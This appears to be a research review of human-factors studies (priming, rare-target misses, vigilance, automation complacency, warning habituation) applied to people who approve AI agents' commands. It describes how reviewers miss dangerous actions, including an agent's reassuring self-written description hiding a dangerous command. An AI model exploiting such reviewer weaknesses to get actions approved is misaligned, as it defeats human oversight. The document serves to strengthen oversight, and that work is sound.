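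Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested how a dispatcher's description affects officers' decisions to shoot, in a randomized experiment with 306 serving officers. According to Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, the officers carried laser guns and faced a video on a large screen. Each officer first heard one of three versions of a call about a possible trespasser. Inlander's newspaper report *Study* states that 62% of the officers shot the man when the call mentioned that he might have a gun, although he pulled out a phone, compared with 6% when the call mentioned that he seemed to be holding a phone.

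If the description left the officers' sensitivity unchanged, it moved their cut-off by about 1.9 standard deviations. The racial difference in the students' cut-off was 0.27. The two experiments are too different to compare exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an explicit description can matter much more than an implicit association.

It was reasonable for the officers to use the description, because a dispatcher's report is usually informative and an officer who waits for certainty may be shot. Relying on it becomes harmful when the report is wrong and they have too little time to find out. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a description that accompanies a command. If the agent writes the description itself, a single misunderstanding can produce both a dangerous command and a reassuring description of it, so the description provides no independent check. People would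 then miss real dangers, whereas the officers' errors were false alarms. The 62% and 6% figures therefore show how strongly people rely on a description, but they don't measure how often a reassuring one would hide a real danger.

Reading about other cases can also affect decisions to shoot. Chicago Booth's *Shoot, or Don’t Shoot?* describes an experiment in which people read a news article about a series of armed robberies before playing the shooting game. Those whose article described Black suspects then set a lower criterion for shooting Black targets than White ones, while those who read about White suspects showed no bias.

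Advance information can worsen judgement, but in Johnson and colleagues' experiments, accurate information about the target's race, given beforehand, was enough to remove racial bias from both officers' and civilians' decisions. This may be because people had time to control their racial associations before the target appeared. If so, that would favour giving reviewers background information before a command is waiting for their answer.

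### Phishing and the pressure of work

Detecting phishing resembles approving commands more closely, since the person has to read text and can normally take as long as she wants. Researchers have started to add time limits to the task. Butavicius, Taib and Han (2022), in *Why people keep falling for phishing scams*, studied time pressure together with the cues that give a deceptive e-mail away. Auton and Sturman (2025), in *Persuasion under pressure*, combined time limits with the persuasion techniques that phishing e-mails use. Studying these factors together matters because extra time helps little when there is no clue to find.

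In an online survey of 122 undergraduates who set their own pace, those who spent longer viewing e-mails were better at recognizing phishing. Impulsivity, self-control and enjoyment of thinking did not correlate significantly with detection, which counts against the idea that only people with careless personalities fall for phishing. The link with viewing time doesn't prove that slowing people down would help, because people who know what to look for may also choose to look for longer.

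*Testing individual differences in phishing vulnerability within an integrated, information processing model* examined people targeted by a real phishing attack. They mostly processed the e-mails superficially, and those who received a lot of e-mail were more likely to be deceived. Urgent wording led people to process more of the message, but it may have drawn their attention away from the signs of fraud.

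Of these findings, the link with e-mail volume is closest to the situation of a reviewer with several agents waiting. But people who receive a lot of e-mail may also receive more phishing or hold different jobs, so volume itself may not have caused the errors.

### From half a second to an approval prompt

The gun experiments measure the effect of cutting a few hundred milliseconds from a decision about something visible. A reviewer may need ten seconds to read a command, and she may still lack the fact that makes it dangerous, so the 36% and 55% losses in d′ can't be used to estimate how much time pressure would affect her. Time pressure should still make her worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones when the prompt contains evidence that takes time to find, such as a file path at the end of a long command.

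Danger was also far more common in the experiments, where it was present in half of all trials. Players could tolerate many false alarms, but a reviewer who interrupted a third of all harmless actions would make an agent almost useless. The civilians' results look worse if we hold the false alarm rate at 5%. Their d′ of 3.18 under the longer deadline would then give a catch rate of about 94%, and their d′ of 1.43 under the shorter one only 41%. The officers' catch rate would fall from 97% to 73%. These figures assume that sensitivity stays the same when danger becomes rare, but it could easily fall as a reviewer's attention wanes.

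The time pressure also comes from a different source. In the gun tasks the experimenter set a deadline, but an approval prompt normally has no deadline. The reviewer hurries because she wants to finish her own task or because other agents need answers. In one respect this kind of haste should do less damage, because she can answer the clear cases at once and spend more time on the doubtful ones, as in the diffusion model.

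But she also has to notice that a case is doubtful. A dangerous command with a familiar name and a reassuring description looks clear at first glance, so she may spend less time on it than on a harmless command that looks strange. The gun experiments can't show this because they set the same time limit for every picture. The shooting games also gave players feedback after every trial, so players learned at once when they had gone too fast. A reviewer often can't find this out so quickly.

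An experiment on self-imposed haste would set no time limit and vary the workload, for example by changing how many agents are waiting or paying participants per finished task. It would record how long people spend on each prompt and what they catch. If busier reviewers catch less overall but do equally well on prompts they read for the same length of time, the workload lowers their performance by shortening their reading. If they do worse even at equal reading times, their attention is suffering too, and a minimum reading time would solve only part of the problem.

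## Experiments on rare dangers and long watches

In the gun experiments, half of all trials contained a weapon. Airport screeners and radiologists, and presumably most people who answer approval prompts, meet real danger far less often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested how rarity alone affects detection. People looked at overlapping, see-through grey photographs, meant to resemble X-rayed luggage, and pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect.

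Wolfe and colleagues suggested that each time people correctly answer "no tool", they give up a little sooner on the next search, until they spend less time searching than it takes to find a tool.

### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people. Half of them had an extra key that reversed their answer to the previous display. The table shows the results. I calculated d′ and c from the average rates of the people without the key.

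| Prevalence | Misses, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | d′ | c | Misses, with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

By these scores alone, rarity made people more reluctant to report a tool but no worse at recognizing one. The false alarm rates rest on very few errors (about six in 9,800 displays at 2% prevalence), so the near-perfect match in d′ is partly luck. It also makes sense to report less readily when tools are rarer. If misses and false alarms each stay as harmful as before, the best c at this d′ rises by about 1.0 as prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, and people raised theirs by about 0.8.

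Results from the correction key complicate this reading. At 2% prevalence, participants who had the key missed 27% of the tools at first, then reversed nearly two thirds of those misses without being told they were wrong. They had seen the tool but had already pressed the usual key. These were slips of action, like those of Payne's students who called a tool a gun and immediately realised their mistake. In the scores, slips towards the common answer are indistinguishable from a higher c.

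Slips don't explain every miss, though. In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips matter much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Their participants took less than three seconds per display. A reviewer who dismisses a prompt with one key every few seconds works more like those participants than like a radiologist.

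Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before accepting an object as a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one. A model with a single criterion could not account for these results. Consistent with these findings, the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that in eye-tracking studies, people look at fewer objects per display as targets become rarer.

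A reviewer facing a long command may stop reading before she reaches the file path, or she may read the path and decide that it is probably fine. Moving the path to the top of the prompt would help with the first failure but not the second.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete evidence on d′ and c. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of 30% or less with one of about 50%. On average, rarity raised c by 1.8 standard deviations of people's scores. It had no reliable effect on d′ (average difference 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The shift in c was no smaller for professionals than for novices.

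The figure of 1.8 is probably too high. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their striking results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked the data to include more than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified. Still, the direction of the shift is about as well established as anything in this field.

The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies where people learned after every display whether they had been right than in studies without feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. In one experiment on spotting road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and begin to count milder cases as threats when real threats become scarce.

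Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for workplaces with little feedback. But someone reviewing an AI agent's commands does get feedback, though it is one-sided. She sees most of the commands she approved work as they should, while a leaked password may produce no visible sign. Her situation seems closer to the laboratory condition with feedback than to the one without.

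### Whether their minds were elsewhere

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in 50% for the others. After one in four displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the 10% group reported mind wandering more often than the 50% group on displays that contained a target. In several of the statistical comparisons, prevalence did not improve the prediction once the model included mind wandering.

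In the paper's discussion, Dewis and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than its title suggests: rarity probably also has some direct effect. There are two further reasons to think so. People whose minds had wandered took longer to answer "no target", whereas rarity makes that answer faster. They were also less accurate on displays without a target, so mind wandering should lower d′, but d′ stays roughly constant across the 29 publications. The experimenters also did not control whose minds wandered or when. Mind wandering probably causes part of the effect, but how much is not yet known.

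### Professionals and very rare targets

Professional screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a study by Wolfe and others of 125 newly trained American airport screeners, tested at the end of their course. They searched simulated bags in five blocks. Threats were rare in every block except the fourth, where half the bags contained one. The screeners found more of the threats in the fourth block, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. But the fourth block was also the only one with feedback, and it came after a lot of practice, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the higher threat rate alone.

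In a cleaner comparison, described in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital breast screening service. They did this over nine months, slowly enough to leave the prevalence almost unchanged. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% in the session, though in the session they also knew they were in a study. An earlier laboratory study, which Fleck and Mitroff cite, had found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. Both findings can be right if rarity made radiologists less willing to report cancer (a change in c) but no worse at telling cases with cancer from those without (d′).

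Dangers may be fairly common overall even when each kind is very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a mobile game about airport screening, with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, and the players weren't trained screeners. But the same problem could easily arise with agents, since a reviewer who has caught several attempts to delete files may be no better prepared the first time an agent tries to upload a credential.

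### Rare phishing e-mails

These tasks all involve pictures, but Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for the effect in text. Their participants did simulated clerical work on 300 e-mails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages (3, 15 or 60 attacks), and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, dropping more steeply as the rate approached zero.

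The success rate of the attacks doesn't show whether d′ fell or c rose. Research on visual search suggests a higher c, but e-mails may differ because a person can skim a message without taking in the part that matters.

Sawyer and Hancock call their finding a "prevalence paradox". Software that blocks most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer, and people then miss a larger share of them. The filter is usually still worth having. Suppose it removes 99 of 100 attacks, lowering the prevalence from 50% to 1%. At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, people would miss 7 of the 100 attacks without the filter, and with it they would have a 30% chance of missing the one that remains. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 7 to 0.3, which is a 23-fold improvement. It would be a hundredfold improvement if people stayed as alert as before.

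### Long watches

The effects of rarity and tiredness are easy to confuse, because people who watch for rare events usually watch for a long time. Fleck and Mitroff separated the two by having half of their participants do the 1,000 displays with rare targets first and the other half do them last. The order made no systematic difference, and people missed rare targets even when they were fresh.

The vigilance decrement, by contrast, is a decline in detection as a watch goes on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in Britain in the 1940s, after reports that airborne radar operators were missing submarines. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and watchers had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. There were twelve double steps in each half hour of a two-hour watch, so the signal was equally rare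 throughout. Watchers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which their performance nearly levelled off.

Later experiments showed that watchers often become more reluctant to respond over time, without becoming less able to see the signal. That ability also tends to decline when events come quickly and watchers have to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

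Psychologists disagree about why performance falls during long watches. One explanation, the resource account, is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it recovers. Its defenders, such as Joel Warm, point out that people rate these dull tasks as demanding and stressful, and that performance falls faster when the task is harder. But nobody can measure this capacity directly. The rival explanation is that the task is too monotonous to hold attention, so the mind drifts to other things. This fits people's reports of mind wandering, but it doesn't explain as well why performance falls faster on harder tasks. Some researchers combine the two and propose that the capacity remains but people lose control over where it goes.

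The accounts suggest different remedies. If watching exhausts people, they need shorter shifts and real rest, whereas bored people might do better with more varied work. Dewis and colleagues' experiment supports the view that mind-wandering causes misses, but it can't settle this dispute because it compared levels of prevalence rather than early and late parts of a watch.

How far the decrement applies to approval prompts is also uncertain. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are transient, while a screener's image stays in view until she moves on. A prompt also stays in view until the reviewer answers it, so a reviewer who drifts off for ten seconds can return to it. But someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past and is supposed to interrupt if one looks wrong is in the same position as Mackworth's watchers.

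### Watching a machine that is usually right

People may also stop checking because they trust the system they are supposed to check. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Participants had to keep the aircraft on course by hand and manage its fuel, while an automatic system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. Sometimes the system failed to respond to a fault, and the participant had to notice and step in. Participants whose system had constant reliability noticed about a third of these failures, while those whose system switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes noticed about four fifths. People monitored the gauges well when that was their only task.

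The researchers called this complacency, though the word may be unfair. Someone with three tasks should look less often at the one that seems under control, and will then miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To show that she was careless, an experimenter has to compare how often she looked with how often she should have.

In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. They reached a similar view of automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from a decision aid or fail to act because the aid gave no warning. Training and instructions did not prevent it. A programmer who writes code while her agent works has competing tasks, and telling her to be careful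 will probably achieve little.

### Bursts of frequent targets

Researchers have tried many ways to make people catch more rare targets, mostly without success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others, which included making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. People then caught more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

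One would expect this if the bursts lower c without changing d′. People learn from the burst that targets are common, and this expectation lasts for a while after targets become rare again. The lack of feedback in the long stretches probably prolongs it, because people get no sign that the burst is over.

The evidence on whether making people answer more slowly helps is mixed. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people penalized for quick answers may wait before they begin to search, in which case the extra time doesn't help.

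Misleading feedback also works. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, part of the manipulation was giving people false information about their performance. But in a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to report cancer. An employer who did this would also be deceiving staff, who might stop believing any feedback once they found out.

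### Planting threats in real work

Many airports test screeners during their ordinary work with threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain that this method adds prerecorded X-ray images of forbidden items to the images of passengers' bags to measure how well screeners detect them. Screeners then learn whether they responded correctly. The method provides the catch rate that ordinary records lack, but it also means that screeners see threats more often.

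*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested a similar arrangement in the laboratory by planting known targets, with feedback, in a search for a T among Ls. As a result, people missed fewer of the rare targets. But when they had to look for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Similarly, in an older experiment with luggage images, showing people water bottles frequently did not help them detect rare guns.

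The main drawback is again more false alarms. Consider the reviewer from the opening example, who sees 10 dangerous actions in 1,000 prompts, catches 6 and wrongly stops about 50 harmless ones. To raise the apparent prevalence from 1% to 10%, someone has to plant 100 tests among those prompts. Suppose this lowers her c by 0.4, roughly the difference between 2% and 10% prevalence in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, and leaves her d′ unchanged. She then catches 7.4 of the 10 real dangers and wrongly stops about 106 harmless actions. For each additional danger she catches, she wrongly stops about 39 more harmless actions and has to review about 70 tests.

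Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does, and other methods may achieve more for the same effort. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted test cases improved sensitivity (in medicine, normally the catch rate) no more than having two people screen each case. Planted tests are better suited to measurement, since they show how often a reviewer misses the kinds of danger that someone thought to plant. But a reviewer who can recognize the tests will score well on them, and her score will overstate how many real dangers she stops.

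## Experiments on repeated warnings

The search experiments used a new picture for each display, but approval prompts look much the same every time, with the same box and buttons and often the same command. Repetition alone can weaken a person's response, even if dangers are common and the person has just started work. Psychologists call this habituation.

### How a response fades

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain habituation with a theory from 1970. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. When the warning appears again, the brain unconsciously compares it with the model. If the two match, the brain suppresses its response and relies on the model, so the warning gets less attention. Each repetition makes the model more stable.

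The theory also predicts that the response partly recovers after a rest without warnings, because the model fades. A warning that looks clearly different should get more attention because it doesn't match the model. But a new warning that resembles the old ones may get a weak response the first time it appears, an effect psychologists call generalization. Reviewers run this risk whenever a dangerous command appears in the same dialog box as hundreds of harmless ones.

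Tired people respond less to everything, so experimenters can test for tiredness by showing something new and checking whether the response returns. It is harder to distinguish habituation from a decision not to read the warnings, but people can often report such a decision, whereas they are unaware of habituation.

Habituation and having little to lose probably both play a part when people ignore real warnings. In a laboratory study that Vance and colleagues cite, 81% of people ignored a download warning, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on online banking with increasingly alarming signs of danger. Two thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. Both groups had presumably seen plenty of warnings in daily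 life, so habituation doesn't explain the gap. More likely, the people using their own passwords were more careful because they had something to lose.

### Warnings in a brain scanner

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to see how soon people habituate to security warnings. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as a rough measure of activity in each part of the brain. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that.

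Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people through a working week, with one session in the scanner each day. The participants saw 40 different warnings, each four times a day for three seconds, and rated how severe each one was. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance changed from one showing to the next. A polymorphic warning could have an added symbol or a red background, or it could jiggle or zoom. The researchers also mixed in new pictures of ordinary software every day, to separate habituation from tiredness.

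An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. People made 9.1 fixations per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, they made about 0.25 fewer each time a warning was repeated, or roughly 0.76 fewer at the fourth showing than at the first. They regained about 0.37 overnight, around half of the day's loss, and the rest accumulated from day to day.

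It is unclear whether rest helps less as the week goes on. In the eye-tracking data, the overnight recovery shrank from day to day. In the scanner data, most of the brain areas that showed recovery did so on days two to four but not on day five, but a direct test showed no significant decline in recovery.

The changing warnings held attention better, losing about 0.20 fixations with each repetition, compared with 0.31 for the warnings that stayed the same. They didn't improve how much attention recovered overnight. Their advantage was also less certain for total looking time, where it was statistically significant only on a lenient, one-sided test.

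Vance and colleagues report that neuroscientists still disagree about why brain activity falls when a picture repeats. Nerve cells may respond less after they have just been active, or the brain may predict what it is about to see and respond less to what it expects. Recent work suggests that both are true. If prediction is part of the cause, people might also come to expect a warning that keeps changing, and its benefit would wear off. A five-day scanner study is too short to test whether this happens.

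### Three weeks of permission warnings

In their second experiment, which lasted three weeks, Vance and colleagues measured decisions. They built a web-based app store for Android phones and told students that it was unrelated to the research team. Every weekday, each student chose three of ten unfamiliar apps, installed them on their own phone and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but some apps requested one of four permissions that students had been instructed to refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. Before starting, the students had passed a quiz on these rules.

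The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of just under five permission warnings a day. At the start they refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. The researchers had made 16 versions of the warning, half of them animated, and gave each student in the second group a new set of four every four days.

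In the study's statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% with the unchanging design and 1.2% with the changing one. The changing design's benefit therefore lasted for the whole experiment, but it only slowed the decline. If the same rates continued, students with changing warnings would also fall to 55% after roughly 150 to 180 warnings. That would take about seven weeks at the experiment's pace, but someone with a busy AI agent might answer that many prompts in a few days.

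A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, although the margin of error includes almost no effect. Prompts spread over several weeks may therefore weaken people's caution less than the same number in one afternoon.

The decline may have a cause other than habituation. None of the risky apps did any harm, so students may have learned that the warnings didn't signal real danger. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet refusals stayed much higher in the group with changing warnings. Their reply is convincing for the 21-point gap between the groups, but such learning could still explain the 11-point drop in the group with changing warnings. Forgetting is a less likely cause, because students could still tell the permissions apart at the end, rating their concern at 6.0 out of 7 for the risky ones and 2.0 for the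 safe ones.

More than a third of the warnings in the experiment involved a risky permission, so extreme rarity can't explain the decline. The share of dangerous actions among approval prompts is probably far lower, and a reviewer who rarely sees one could be affected by both repetition and rarity.

### When routine messages dull the response to a new one

Most people habitually accept software licence agreements without reading them. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested whether this habit affects how they answer other questions. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions that differed in wording and presentation. The more the dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more often people accepted. Polite requests and button labels that made clear the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent, although earlier findings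 in social psychology had suggested the opposite.

Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the online help to tell considered answers from automatic ones. They argue that people recognize the look of a licence agreement and accept by reflex. The experiment is unusually large and its users were making real choices, but it didn't vary how many licence agreements people had seen before, so the role of past repetition is an inference. People may also have accepted because they believed such a dialog left them no real choice.

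In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) controlled how many notifications people saw before a security request. They hired 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds for each picture and a small loss of pay for each mistake. After each picture, people had to click "continue" to dismiss a notification showing their score. At some point, a security request, apparently from an outside website, replaced the notification. Some people got this request after their first picture, before any notifications, and others after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14. The table gives the share who agreed to the request, converted from the odds in the researchers' model. Each percentage is based on about 60 people.

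| Request | Resemblance to the notification | Agreed, no notifications before | Agreed, after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Very close | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros (small programs) | Slight | 13% | 8% |

People were much more likely to share their location once they had got used to clicking the notifications away, even though the notifications had nothing to do with security and nobody had seen the security request before. They also answered that request about 1.1 seconds sooner. The result for the add-on was in the same direction but could be chance.

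To test for tiredness, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security request. People took about as long to respond to the duck after 14 notifications as they did at the start, so tiredness doesn't explain the faster answers to security requests. The researchers acknowledge that people may still have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

The evidence that resemblance matters is weaker, because the requests differed in content as well as appearance. People may think saving an unknown program is a bad idea, however many notifications they have seen. Answers to that request also became about half a second faster. Vance and colleagues count this as no change, but by their own figures such a difference would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

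*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, supports the role of resemblance with two field experiments and an fMRI study. The carry-over from notifications to warnings was smaller when the two looked different or had to be answered in different ways. The paper also argues that the carry-over can happen even when people consciously know a warning from a notification, so telling a reviewer that some prompts matter more than others may not be enough.

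AI agents usually show routine notifications and important warnings in the same kind of prompt. To make the prompts for dangerous commands look different, the software would first have to recognize those commands. Even an imperfect classifier could help by keeping most harmless commands out of the distinctive prompt. But a dangerous command that the classifier missed would appear in the routine prompt, where the reviewer expects nothing serious.

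### Making people look at the decisive line

Changing a warning's appearance draws attention to the whole box. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues instead tried to draw attention to the one line on which the decision depended. They tested several mechanisms that disabled the button for the risky option until the user had waited or done something. These mechanisms appeared only when the user moved the mouse towards that button, so the user could always refuse at once.

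| Device | What happens before the risky button works | Can she finish without reading the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving highlight | A yellow highlight travels from the button to the line in two seconds | Yes |
| Gradual reveal | The line appears letter by letter over four seconds | Yes |
| Request | A pop-up asks her to look at the line, and she clicks "OK" | Yes |
| Swipe | She moves the mouse across the line | Yes, but she has to find it |
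| Retyping | She types out the text of the line, with pasting disabled | Hardly |

In the first experiment, people recruited online reviewed games on what seemed to be outside websites. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which showed a fake Windows dialog for installing a Microsoft plugin that the site supposedly needed. The publisher's name was either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". The dialog in the second experiment requested permission for either a website cookie or access to all the files on the computer. Each participant saw only one dialog. The best devices cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half, although only the first experiment was large enough for a statistically significant result.

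The third experiment added heavy repetition. People clicked through the same dialog many times while the device kept drawing their attention to a line that had no bearing on their decision. Then the line changed to contain what they needed to know. People with the devices that delayed the button were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with the plain dialog.

The experiment was a severe test because it had taught people that the line was useless. But even with the devices, many people remained uninformed. Vance and colleagues say in their summary of the experiment that only 14% of users noticed the change immediately. If this figure is for the plain dialog, even three times as many is still fewer than half. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) compared four frequencies of exposure and found that showing dialogs more often cut the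 share of people who noticed a change immediately to a third.

These results don't support a plain countdown on the "Yes" button. Even the devices that only made people wait showed something moving on or towards the important line during the delay. During a plain countdown, a reviewer can look at another window.

Retyping is different because it is hard to copy a line without reading its letters. A reviewer who has approved the same directory fifty times might type its name from memory, but if the directory had changed, the software would reject the old name and she would have to look at the new one. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected retyping to annoy people but thought it might suit decisions with especially severe consequences.

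Having to copy a name ensures that a reviewer reads it, but not that she understands what the command would do. Anyone who looks closely at "Microsoft" spelled with an extra "i" and two zeros can see the danger. But in the "cancel my job" case, a reviewer could copy the job's name perfectly without learning that it belonged to a colleague. Asking her what the command would do, or to whom, would test her understanding more directly.

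### The missing harmless cases

A weaker brain response to a warning doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. In a talk reported by Temple University (2017), Kirwan, one of the researchers behind the scanner studies, said that habituation isn't necessarily bad, since the brain has no reason to devote all its resources to everything. Someone who recognizes a warning at a glance may also refuse it just as quickly. In the scanner, participants rated 99.8% of the images and judged the warnings more severe than the ordinary software pictures, so they could still tell the two apart even though they looked less.

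The app-store experiment measured decisions, but Vance and colleagues analysed only the risky apps. With the unchanging warnings, the catch rate (the share of risky apps that students refused) fell from 87% to 55%. The false alarm rate (the share of safe apps they refused) is unknown. If students refused 5% of the safe apps throughout, their d′ fell from about 2.8 to 1.8, meaning that they became much worse at telling risky apps from safe ones. If their refusals of safe apps fell from 5% to 0.4%, their d′ didn't change and they only became more willing to install apps. The store also showed about 4,550 warnings with only safe permissions, and students' responses to those could have helped decide between the two explanations.

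Warnings that flash or flip over may help people notice a risky permission, but they may also make people uneasy about every app. That concern is realistic, because in an earlier study by Bravo-Lillo and others, redesigned security warnings made people more cautious but no better at telling high risks from low ones. The plugin experiments included harmless dialogs, with the genuine publisher's name or a request for only a cookie, so they provide the comparison that the app-store analysis lacks. But each person saw only one dialog, so those experiments can't show how repetition changes people's ability to tell risky dialogs from harmless ones.

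## Field records of warnings, alarms and security checks

People in an experiment usually have little to lose, and many of them know that someone is watching. Browser makers, hospitals and aviation authorities have records of what people do with warnings in real work. Most of these records give the share of warnings that people dismissed, which is called the click-through rate for browsers and the override rate for drug alerts. A high rate looks like a high miss rate, but like an approval rate it combines two things:

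share dismissed = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × share of false warnings dismissed

Here p is the share of warnings that are true. When p is small, the second term is nearly the whole total, and dismissing a false warning is usually the right decision. Measuring the miss rate requires knowing which warnings were true, and in real work people seldom know.

### Browser warnings that are nearly always true

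Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted 25,405,944 warnings shown between 28 April and 5 July 2013 to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data. The warnings were for sites that install harmful software (malware), phishing sites, and sites whose identity the browser couldn't confirm (certificate warnings).

| Warning | Firefox: clicked through | Firefox: warnings counted | Chrome: clicked through | Chrome: warnings counted |
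|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 2,163,866 | 23.2% | 6,040,082 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 100,004 | 18.0% | 386,350 |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 10,976 | 70.2% | 16,704,666 |

(The percentages are for the standard version of each browser, except that Firefox's certificate figure comes from a test version. The counts cover all versions.)

Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from the same Google list of dangerous sites. Akhawe and Felt regard false entries on that list as rare enough to ignore, so p is close to 1 and the click-through rate is roughly the miss rate. By that measure, people missed 7% to 23% of these dangers, far fewer than security experts had expected from the laboratory studies of the previous decade.

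People may still disbelieve a true warning. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its average. If a well-known site carried one advertisement from an address listed as malicious, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, whereas Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Akhawe and Felt think Chrome users didn't believe warnings about sites they trusted.

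These warnings also rarely appeared for harmless sites. Someone who obeyed every one unread would have had a catch rate of almost 100%, so the figures measure how willing people are to obey a reliable warning, not how well they can tell a dangerous site from a safe one. An ordinary approval prompt appears before harmless commands too, so seeing one doesn't mean the command is dangerous. The closest equivalent to these warnings would be a prompt shown only for commands that software had already identified as dangerous with almost no errors.

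Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. People on Chrome's most experimental version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be less afraid of risk, but they inferred skill from the choice of software, and the pattern doesn't hold for every warning. If they are right, this is a concern for human approval of AI agents' actions, because the reviewers are often programmers.

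### Certificate warnings, which are mostly false

A certificate warning can mean an attacker is intercepting the connection, but a badly configured website causes the same warning. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt believe that false warnings are much more common than attacks, although nobody knows the true attack rate. Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks succeeded.

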